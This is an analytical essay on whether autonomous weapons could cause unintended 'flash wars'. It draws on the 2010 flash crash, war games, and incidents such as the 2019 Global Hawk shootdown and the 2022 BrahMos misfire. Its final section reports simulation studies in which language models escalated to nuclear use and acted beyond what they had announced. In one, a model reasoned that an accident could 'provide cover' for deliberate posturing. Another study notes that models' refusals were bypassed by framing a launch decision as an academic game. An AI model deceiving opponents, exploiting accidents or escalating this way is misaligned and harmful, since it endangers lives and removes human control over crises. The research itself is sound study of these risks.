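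Using records that identified each trading account, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower investors. In a later version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues reported that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Their programs had apparently not malfunctioned, but their usual behaviour was harmful that day. An army would not find this kind of problem by checking each of its weapons for faults.

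Researchers still disagree about what triggered the crash, even though they had time-stamped trading records and no enemy was withholding evidence. After a clash between two automated forces, each government would have only its own records and might have to decide within hours who started it.

### From one engagement to many

The crash can be mapped onto an imaginary confrontation between two navies in a narrow strait, both of which have sent out armed autonomous drones:

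| In the market | In the strait |
|---|---|
| A program begins a large sale while investors are nervous | A drone mistakes a sharp turn by a foreign drone for an attack and shoots it down |
| Other programs buy, then sell again within seconds | The second navy's drones, set to return fire, destroy the drone that fired and two others nearby |
| The first program treats the extra volume as a reason to sell faster | The first navy's coastal batteries treat the losses as the start of an offensive and fire at the ship that launched the drones |
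| The fall spreads from the E-mini to thousands of shares | Other ships and batteries on both sides receive the warning and open fire |
| Traders try to find out whether there has been a catastrophe | Ministers learn that sailors have died and that the fighting has spread |

Investigators reconstructed the market events from records, but nobody has observed two states' autonomous weapons escalating in this way. The crash does show that programs with different owners can produce an outcome in minutes that none of the owners wanted. There have been similar cases. LSE's business blog points to a "Flash Rally" in US government debt in October 2014, and Altmann and Sauer describe a biology textbook whose price rose to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other. Whether weapons would behave similarly depends on how armies program them.

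As with the selling program, the outcome depends on how strongly each step provokes the next. If each automated attack provokes an average of 0.8 further attacks, one mistake leads to about five attacks in all and the fighting dies out. If the average is 1.2, the exchange tends to grow until the forces run out of weapons or targets, or somebody stops it. A government cannot calculate this average in advance, because it depends partly on the other side's software.

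Falling share prices also eventually attract bargain hunters, whose buying slows the fall. Battles lack this check, because losing several ships does not make a force less inclined to shoot. On the other hand, the crash in individual shares deepened because so many firms withdrew from the market, whereas withdrawing forces from a battle usually calms it. Weapons that stopped firing whenever they met something unexpected would be much less dangerous than trading systems that stopped trading for the same reason, though they would also be easier to defeat.

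### The advantage of haste

Armies may adopt fast automatic replies even though they know these are dangerous, because being slow is dangerous too. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that the worst thing anyone can build into military forces is a premium on haste, meaning an advantage for whoever strikes first or hits back quickest. A government that would lose little by waiting an hour can use the time to find out whether an alarm is false, but if it might lose its forces in that hour, it has to consider acting on the alarm, and so does its opponent. Autonomous weapons could reduce the hour to seconds, which is too little time for any government to deliberate.

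Suspicion of a rival also drives the decision to automate. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer quote this as evidence that this restraint may not last.

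Work described a conditional preference, which is different from wanting autonomous weapons whatever anyone else does. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better:

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Government keeps human approval** | 10 | −20 |
| **Government automates** | 8 | −5 |

This government likes mutual restraint best, so it would hold back if it were certain that its rival would too. If the chance that the rival automates is *p*, keeping human approval is worth 10 − 30*p* on average and automating is worth 8 − 13*p*, so the government should automate once *p* is above about 12%. If the rival reasons in the same way, each may automate on a fairly small suspicion of the other. Suspicion is hard to dispel because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon needs human approval to use force.

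The result depends heavily on how much the slower side loses. If the −20 in the table were −6, the government could keep human approval until it thought the chance of its rival automating was about two in three. So the argument for an unavoidable race depends on the military claim that forces which wait for human approval will be badly beaten.

Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) make the strongest form of this claim in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. David Petraeus commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The essay predicts that autonomous systems will operate in units as large as a platoon or even a battalion, and that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". But its main evidence is that jamming in Ukraine cuts the links between drones and their operators. Jamming is a reason to build weapons that can finish a mission alone, but it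 doesn't show that waiting a few seconds for approval loses battles when the links work.

The two authors also accept the danger, warning that if one side's systems attack at machine speed and the other's defences respond in kind, both could within minutes be in an exchange "that no human commander intended or authorized". They propose that commanders set limits in advance on areas, times, targets and prohibited actions, and specify when a weapon should abort, while people keep the decision to escalate. Such limits would help, especially if they kept weapons away from the other side's territory and ships. But each limit governs only one side's weapons. In the imaginary strait, every drone and battery could stay within its limits and the fighting could still spread, because no limit covered the two forces together.

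According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz identifies two features of autonomous weapons that matter for stability, speed and reduced human control. The distinction is useful because a loitering munition that nobody can recall may cause an unwanted attack even if it is slow, while a very fast ship defence with an alert supervisor may shoot only at missiles. A flash war requires both speed and people's inability to interrupt it.

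### No exchange to ring the bell

Scharre described the main difference between markets and wars in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Regulators can manage flash crashes with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have none. Altmann and Sauer add that stock exchanges have an authority above the traders that can enforce shared rules, while states do not. Altmann and Sauer are slightly wrong about the 2010 crash, since they credit circuit breakers set up by the monitoring authorities with stopping it. The market-wide breakers never tripped because prices had not fallen far enough, and it was the Chicago exchange's own safeguard that stopped trading in the E-mini.

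This correction makes the comparison with war more worrying. The official safeguards had thresholds that did not suit the event, and regulators fixed them only afterwards. They introduced five-minute pauses in trading for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Later, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, they added price bands outside which shares cannot trade. They also banned the token prices that had let shares sell for a cent. Regulators could learn from one bad afternoon because most of the damage was reversible, which would not be true if autonomous weapons sank a ship.

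A pause in a market also stops everyone at once, so no trader is put at a disadvantage by stopping. A government that switches off its weapons during an exchange of fire cannot be sure that its opponent will stop too. The opponent may keep shooting, either deliberately or because its own weapons have not detected the change. Two governments could agree before a crisis on a procedure for stopping together, but each would have to trust the other to follow it while its forces were under attack.

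Wars, however, move much more slowly than markets. A ship at 30 knots takes more than two and a half hours to cover 150 kilometres, and an anti-ship missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes. If the forces in the strait were that far apart, three rounds of firing, each in reply to the last, would take at least half an hour, and leaders might use that time to telephone each other. Altmann and Sauer themselves point out that missile flight times gave Cold War officers the chance to double-check false alarms.

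Distance helps less if the software fires back as soon as it detects a launch, without waiting for the missile to arrive. Two batteries 150 kilometres apart could both fire within seconds, and the ten minutes of flight would then leave time only to prevent further shots, unless someone could abort the missiles in the air. But the long flight does give a government a reason to program its battery to wait, if the battery can survive the first strike.

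The danger is therefore greatest where deciding takes longer than attacking. A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is why Altmann and Sauer worry about swarms deployed close together. Computer code can cross the world in a fraction of a second, and Work named cyber operations as one field where the United States would delegate decisions to machines. But while a program can block an intrusion at once, it can usually do serious damage in return only if somebody has already found a way into the other side's networks.

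### A clash or a war

Automated systems could cause a regional war only if they controlled decisions well above the level of a single weapon, since a drone that returns fire cannot order a fleet to sea or approve an attack on airfields. At least 30 countries operate defences with autonomous modes, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, but these shoot down incoming weapons under human supervision. Two warships' missile defences could not start a fight with each other, because neither fires until something is already approaching. A loop of automated attacks and responses would require offensive weapons, or defences that attack the source of incoming fire.

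The "hyperwar" discussed in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* is closer to what a regional flash war would need. In it, people may be almost entirely absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Petraeus and Flanagan predict autonomous units that would be a step in that direction, but they say that weapons autonomous from launch exist "only in fledgling form" and that the United States has no joint doctrine for such units. Altmann and Sauer also limit their argument to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. For now, a short clash between machines in one place is much easier to imagine than a regional war between machines.

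Human decisions could still widen a short clash. On 6 May, people who saw the fall in prices caused by the programs could not tell whether it was an error or the first sign of a disaster. Many withdrew from the market, which made matters worse. A minister who learns that machines have sunk two ships in three minutes faces the same uncertainty, and may think that waiting for an explanation would give the enemy time to sink more.

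### Speed that buys time

Some kinds of automation would give this minister more time. Suppose a ship's crew has 120 seconds between detecting an aircraft and the last moment they can safely fire. If the crew takes 90 seconds to identify the aircraft by hand, the captain has 30 seconds to decide whether firing makes sense. Software that identifies it in 10 seconds would give the captain 110 seconds, nearly four times as long, without delaying the shot.

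Faster warning could have the same effect in markets. Yueshen suggests that measuring how far prices had drifted apart between exchanges might have given investors three to ten minutes' warning of the crash. Several trading firms had also designed their systems to pause automatically so that people could assess the situation, but too many paused at once. An army could likewise program its drones to report a sudden burst of firing and pull back until someone had assessed the incident.

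The benefit lasts only if commanders let the captain keep the saved time. They could instead use it to have the ship engage more targets, or move the ship closer to the enemy, where the crew has less than 120 seconds. A rival with faster missiles would also shorten the 120 seconds. If it fell to 20, the captain would have only 10 seconds even with the quick software, and there would again be a case for letting the machine fire by itself.

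## War games and real incidents: how governments respond to what machines do

There is no public record of a crisis in which one state's autonomous weapon attacked another state's forces without its government intending it. Researchers have mostly studied how leaders would respond through war games, in which officers and officials act out an imaginary crisis. They can also learn from a few real incidents in which governments had to respond to lost drones, a missile launched by mistake and a swarm of stray aircraft.

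### A war game in East Asia

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It is set in a future where China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate that fast too.

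The two sides used people in opposite ways. China's players left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews on their ships and submarines. The American and Japanese players made the decisions themselves and put more machines in harm's way. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published an account of the moves:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advises its commanders. The carrier is so old-fashioned that this does little harm.
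2. Japan and the United States hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watches.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China turns to submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sinks a cargo ship with no crew.
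5. Japan and the United States send uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines. China shoots them down.
6. Japan and the United States sink a Chinese submarine that has a crew. These are the first deaths.
7. China fires missiles at both fleets and kills some of their sailors. The fleets withdraw out of range, and China declares victory.

The American players said that if the game had gone on, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

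RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but judging by the list of moves, speed seems to have played a smaller part. Human players took the largest step, sinking the submarine, after losing only machines. The machines contributed in other ways. One recommended a blockade that the other side could not interpret, and the lack of crews made several attacks seem low-stakes until the other side ran out of patience. Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

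RAND's researchers thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are at risk of attack. But caution put the American and Japanese players at a disadvantage, because China chose when to escalate and they could only react. Petraeus and Flanagan go further and claim that the side that waits for human approval will lose.

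One game can suggest how a crisis might go wrong, but not how often that would happen. Even if only one in 20 such crises ended in deaths, RAND might have happened to play that one. Different American players might have left the submarine alone.

### Signals without a sender

A military signal works only if the other side can tell what its sender meant. Haas writes of an "additional actor" because a government watching a foreign drone turn towards its coast must guess both what the foreign leaders want and what the drone will do regardless of them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (The National Interest, 2014), he describes another problem that could arise before anyone fires. Autonomous weapons may be much harder to find once they are active, so an enemy has a reason to destroy them in their bases. Their owner then has a reason to activate them early, which gives the enemy a reason to attack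 even sooner.

Haas did not treat this as wholly new. He also conceded in The National Interest that the Cold War's Strategic Air Command followed a logic of its own, sometimes without effective political supervision. General Power's unencrypted broadcast in 1962 is a good example.

Some of RAND's players tried to signal resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were, much as a government might put its forces on alert. An opponent can see bombers move, but a software setting is as hard to verify as the program of Kennedy's imaginary robotic ships. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

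Replacing people with machines may weaken a signal of commitment, even when a person controls the machines. Schelling wrote that a small American garrison could not stop an invasion of an ally, but its soldiers could "die heroically, dramatically", after which Washington would have to act. Leys imagines Congress replacing American troops on the border between the two Koreas with robotic sentries. South Korea might then doubt that the United States would fight for it. The United States could try to restore its credibility by programming the sentries to attack automatically and ignore recall orders, but then a glitch or a large military exercise might start a war.

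The evidence from games is mixed. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better, but that allies may not see replacing them as a weaker commitment. *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (Military Times, 2019) describes another game, in which players choosing between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft sometimes picked the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both.

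### Not knowing what the other side has

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two experimental war games from 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, advised an imaginary country in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival over a small ally. Researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group received an estimate of how much the rival relied on AI, while the other knew only that the rival had AI. The rival made the same increasingly violent moves against both groups over three rounds, whatever the players did.

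In the opening round, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly in overall severity, but players who did not know the rival's capabilities chose mid-level responses 60% of the time, compared with 36% in the informed group. CSIS interprets these choices as attempts to test the rival. In the last round, after large conventional attacks, the uninformed players retaliated significantly harder, though still without nuclear weapons. The two groups gave similar assessments of the risk of nuclear escalation.

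The opening round cannot support CSIS's argument against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing that view would require a third group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS recommends for future work. With 29 players, the games could also have missed a moderate effect. The AI in the games analysed information and advised leaders rather than choosing targets. The harder response in the last round is more informative, since it suggests that a government may use more force to be safe when it doesn't understand its rival's machines.

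### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied what happens after a government loses an aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell with 30 minutes to recommend a response. In every team's scenario, the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 propeller plane whose crew of four had died.

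| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The players who had lost a drone joked about it. One asked where to bury the survivors, and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still wanted to prevent further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. A team that had lost a crewed plane argued about whether to move forces into position first or strike immediately, and settled on destroying a single missile site.

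Lin-Greenberg says seven games are too few for statistical inference. Still, if the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have put all three teams that favored a strike in the crewed group only 1 time in 35. He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They too preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

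The real-world comparison Lin-Greenberg opens with supports the same conclusion. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. This is a single pair of events, and the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months.

Officers may be readier to strike than the leaders they advise. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 men aboard. The United States sent a large fleet, but President Nixon ordered no attack. Kennedy did not retaliate for Major Anderson's death either. So the experiments are better evidence about what military planners would recommend than about what a president would do.

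Restraint after losing a drone may also invite more attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports that another war game showed leaders are more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expect no retaliation. One of his teams planned to send fighter escorts with its next drones and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again. The escorts would have put pilots back in danger, on flights where Katunia had already shown that it would shoot.

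### An order or a malfunction

After an unexplained attack, the victim has to decide whether anyone ordered it. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shooting down a Turkish jet with several politicians aboard. Russia says the targeting software may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Leys thinks the excuse could be useful even if it is false, because the United States could propose inspections instead of joining a war on the side of its ally, Turkey.

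In another of his scenarios, an American autonomous aircraft attacks a Chinese air-defence system, and the two destroy each other. No logs survive to show why either machine acted. Each government accuses the other of starting the fight, and they go to war. The facts are equally unclear in both scenarios, but only the Turkish one includes somebody with influence who wants a way out.

There is some evidence that blaming a machine would not work well. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than an accident involving only human operators. Perhaps they felt that a government that deploys such a weapon has accepted the risk. They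 were also less willing to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. So governments might be more cautious about acting on a warning from AI, but more inclined to retaliate when an AI-enabled weapon kills their troops.

These results don't contradict the drone experiments, because those varied what the victim lost, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg varied what caused the loss. Neither study tested the case that matters most for a clash between machines, in which one side's autonomous weapon destroys the other side's drone and nobody dies.

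More recent experiments have tended to study what people think of their own side's weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) examined how autonomy affects Americans' support for using force, their trust in the systems, and whom they blame when a mistake kills civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that most such experiments use American respondents and often involve terrorist targets. There is much less research on how officials would respond to another state's autonomous weapon. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* calls the evidence on AI and nuclear escalation "nascent" at best, and raises the possibility that leaders who know the risks will be more careful about where they use AI.

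### The Global Hawk, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Washington had blamed Iran for attacks on two tankers in the area a week earlier. Iran admitted firing the missile and said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said the drone had been over international waters.

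Nobody doubted that Iran had shot down the American drone, but President Donald Trump said he found it hard to believe that the attack was intentional and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" might have been responsible. He nevertheless approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries that evening, then called them off at the last moment. He explained that a general had told him about 150 people would die, which he said was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

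Trump said that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference." The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also attributes the restraint to the aircraft being a drone. Iran seems to have thought similarly, since one of its commanders said it had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American plane flying nearby. In December, after a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq, the United States bombed the militia it held responsible, and within a week it killed General Soleimani.

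Still, the loss of an uncrewed aircraft brought the United States within minutes of attacking Iran. Trump said he stopped the strikes because of the number of Iranians who would die, and that number would have been the same if the Global Hawk had carried a crew. An automatic retaliation system would have needed some rule about proportionality, which the president and the advisers who recommended the strikes apparently judged differently.

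### The missile that landed in Pakistan, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan at supersonic speed and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged some property. Outside experts identified it as a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India can use against ships and land targets.

Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for about seven minutes but could not know whether the launch was intentional. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and said it deeply regretted the incident. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their militaries, and asked for a joint investigation but did not get one. In August the Indian air force attributed the launch to human error rather than a malfunction, and dismissed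 three officers who it said had departed from standard procedures.

Pakistan reportedly prepared to fire a missile in reply, but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. The suspicion was reasonable because India had fired only one missile, at no obvious target, and was not preparing for war. A ceasefire on the disputed border in Kashmir had also mostly held for a year. Petrov reasoned similarly about the five missiles on his screen, although Pakistan, unlike him, could inspect the wreckage afterwards.

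Of the three incidents, this one is closest to an unwanted attack by an autonomous weapon, because the missile crossed a border without its government's consent. The missile did not choose a target, and people caused the launch, but Pakistan had to interpret the flight without knowing that. Pakistan's restraint depended on that month being calm. In May 2025, when the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, Pakistan would almost certainly have taken the same flight for a deliberate attack.

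### Drones over Poland, September 2025

During a large Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, some from Belarus. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four, the first time NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over an allied country. The others crashed, and many were cheap decoys without explosives. Nobody was killed. The worst damage was to a house, apparently caused by a missile from a Polish jet.

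The governments involved never agreed on what Russia had intended. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had planned no attacks on targets in Poland, while Belarus said electronic jamming had thrown the drones off course. Trump said it could have been a mistake. The number of drones made an accident harder to believe, but heavy jamming in one area could divert many at once.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the drone incursion was reckless whether or not it was intentional. Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which obliges them to talk but not to fight. NATO then sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border. These steps made sense whether Russia had been testing NATO or had lost control of its drones, while a retaliatory strike would have made sense only if the incursion was deliberate.

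It also mattered that nobody had died, but deaths would not necessarily have led to war. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and some early reports said it was Russian. Poland and its allies waited for the evidence, which indicated that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had gone astray. They could wait because no further missiles were arriving.

### Fewer deaths, more incidents

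These incidents show how governments behave when they have lost a machine or can't tell what an intruding one was meant to do. None involved an autonomous attack, so they don't show how a government would respond if another state's autonomous weapon killed its soldiers. The three peaceful endings are also weak evidence that such incidents are safe. Even if half of such incidents led to fighting, three in a row would end peacefully one time in eight.

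This restraint counts in favour of uncrewed weapons, but these weapons also make governments more willing to take risks. An early version of Lin-Greenberg's paper, *Wargame of Drones* (2018), argued that drones lead states to use force more often but also help limit escalation. The later version cites research finding that American presidents, officials and voters are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Leys thinks that using autonomous weapons to patrol disputed territory may similarly make crises "more likely but less dangerous".

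Whether this trade makes war less likely depends on how large each effect is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals shoot down a total of two of each other's crewed aircraft a year, and that each loss has a 2% chance of starting a war. The yearly risk is about 4%. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to start a war, the rivals could lose 20 drones a year at about the same risk. Losing ten would roughly halve the risk, and losing 40 would roughly double it.

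Nobody has measured how much more often states lose drones than they would lose crewed aircraft in the same disputes. The difference could be large, since Russia would have been very unlikely to let 20 crewed aircraft cross into Poland in one night. The danger of each loss may also grow. Lin-Greenberg expects governments to become less tolerant as losses mount, particularly if they have few drones, and RAND's American and Japanese players sank the submarine only after a series of attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft.

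Most of this concerns the missing crew rather than autonomy. By Scharre's rule of comparison, shooting down a remotely piloted drone should cause about as much anger as shooting down an autonomous one. The difference matters when the drones themselves fire. A remote pilot can decline to fire at a ship with sailors aboard, whereas an autonomous weapon that mistakes the ship for a target will kill people, and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were less forgiving of such a mistake than of a human one. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for unarmed drones and weakest for armed autonomous ones.

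Governments can also reduce the number of incidents. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a game about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft (Breaking Defense, 2024). Existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air are ambiguous about such craft or do not cover them. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then broke its word.

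## Language models in simulated crises: whether newer AI reads context better

When Scharre published *Army of None* in 2018, no machine could work out what another party intended, and his argument about crises relied on that. A weapon could detect a foreign drone turning towards it, but could not guess whether the other government meant to attack or only to give a warning. Researchers have since put large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries in simulated crises. The models write sensible accounts of what their opponents want and often predict what those opponents will do. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore have to show that machines judge intentions too unreliably, or act badly on their conclusions, because they can no longer argue that machines are unable to consider intentions at all.

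### Predicting an opponent

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three companies have since released stronger models. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced its own, and then chose an action that could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.

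Payne ranked the options on a scale that the models could not see, with all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual choice 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. The 50-point margin is lenient in the early stages of a crisis, because all 11 conventional options lie between 3 and 100. A forecast of border incursions, at 50, counts as accurate whether the opponent recalls a few attachés or starts an all-out conventional war. Most of the nuclear options are much further apart, so a forecast there has to be nearly exact to count as accurate.

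The models' written assessments are better evidence that they could judge how an opponent would behave. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them". At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at middle levels it escalated further than it had announced 70% of the time.

The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four against other models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to winning with two turns left. It took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking" and expected nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities with nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide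 a real strike, but it made the very human mistake of expecting the pattern to continue and forecast one more threat.

Payne also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. A model that understood how the accident looked to the other side could explain it in a public statement to calm the crisis, or it could exploit the accident. On one occasion, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing.

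The models also had much of the situation interpreted for them. A text panel showed them what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and marked any action that had gone far beyond the announcement. By contrast, General Grechko had to decide from a radar track whether to shoot down the U-2 in 1962, and he could not reach his superior.

### How readily models escalate

Concern about this began with Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, they had one model run eight countries for 14 days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A second model described the consequences. They tested five models, with ten runs from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They told the models in the prompt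 that their actions would have real consequences.

Each action earned points, from −2 for de-escalation and 4 for posturing up to 60 for a nuclear strike, and the researchers averaged the daily totals. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. Some runs jumped by more than half in a single day, without a pattern that the researchers could have used to predict it. These are the results from the calm start:

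| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions, non-nuclear | Nuclear strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

The score is a poor guide to violence because fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although of the two only Llama attacked anyone. The last two columns are more informative. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in which people rate a model's answers, was by far the most violent. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

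Small changes in how people use a model can greatly change how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Its average score was 6.4. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced this to 3.3. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score to 2.8 and eliminated nuclear strikes.

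Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Ten runs of one small model cannot support such a broad claim, and even the calmer versions escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that did nothing would have scored very well. It does show that the tendency to escalate is not fixed. But if adding fewer than fifty words can calm a model, a careless or hostile user could presumably make it more aggressive with a similarly short addition.

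Payne's results were more violent than Rivera and colleagues', despite the newer models. By his count, 95% of games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. That count includes every choice above a certain point on the scale, even two options that only threaten a strike, so the share of games in which the weapons were used may be lower. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, mockingly titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* after this two-to-one ratio, questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. The objection is fair for all-out war, though in one of the two cases GPT-5.2 had already ordered several nuclear strikes.

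### Why the results differ

A simulation's rules and the options it offers both affect what models choose. In Payne's game, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". This is less puzzling given that conceding tended to lose territory. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. It repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it 19% of the time. Most of those responses favored combining the listed options or attaching conditions, as a diplomat would.

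The wording of goals has a similar effect. Payne's deadlines came with frightening stories. In one, the side that strikes first will probably survive, and in another, defeat means the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Jensen and colleagues isolated the wording better by adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike to otherwise identical questions. With these additions, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4 to 8 percentage points more often. Changing the country had a larger effect. Across all models, 31% of choices were nuclear when the models advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect good reading of context, since nuclear states have different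 doctrines.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent describes a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons, so nobody can retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the main result, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine played once Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore not show what it would advise in a real crisis, although a military planner could also present a real decision as an exercise.

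Training text is another likely influence. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they calm down, and that models learn this imbalance. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private, where they never reach the training data. Novels and films probably have a similar effect, since escalation makes a crisis more exciting. Nobody has tested these explanations properly.

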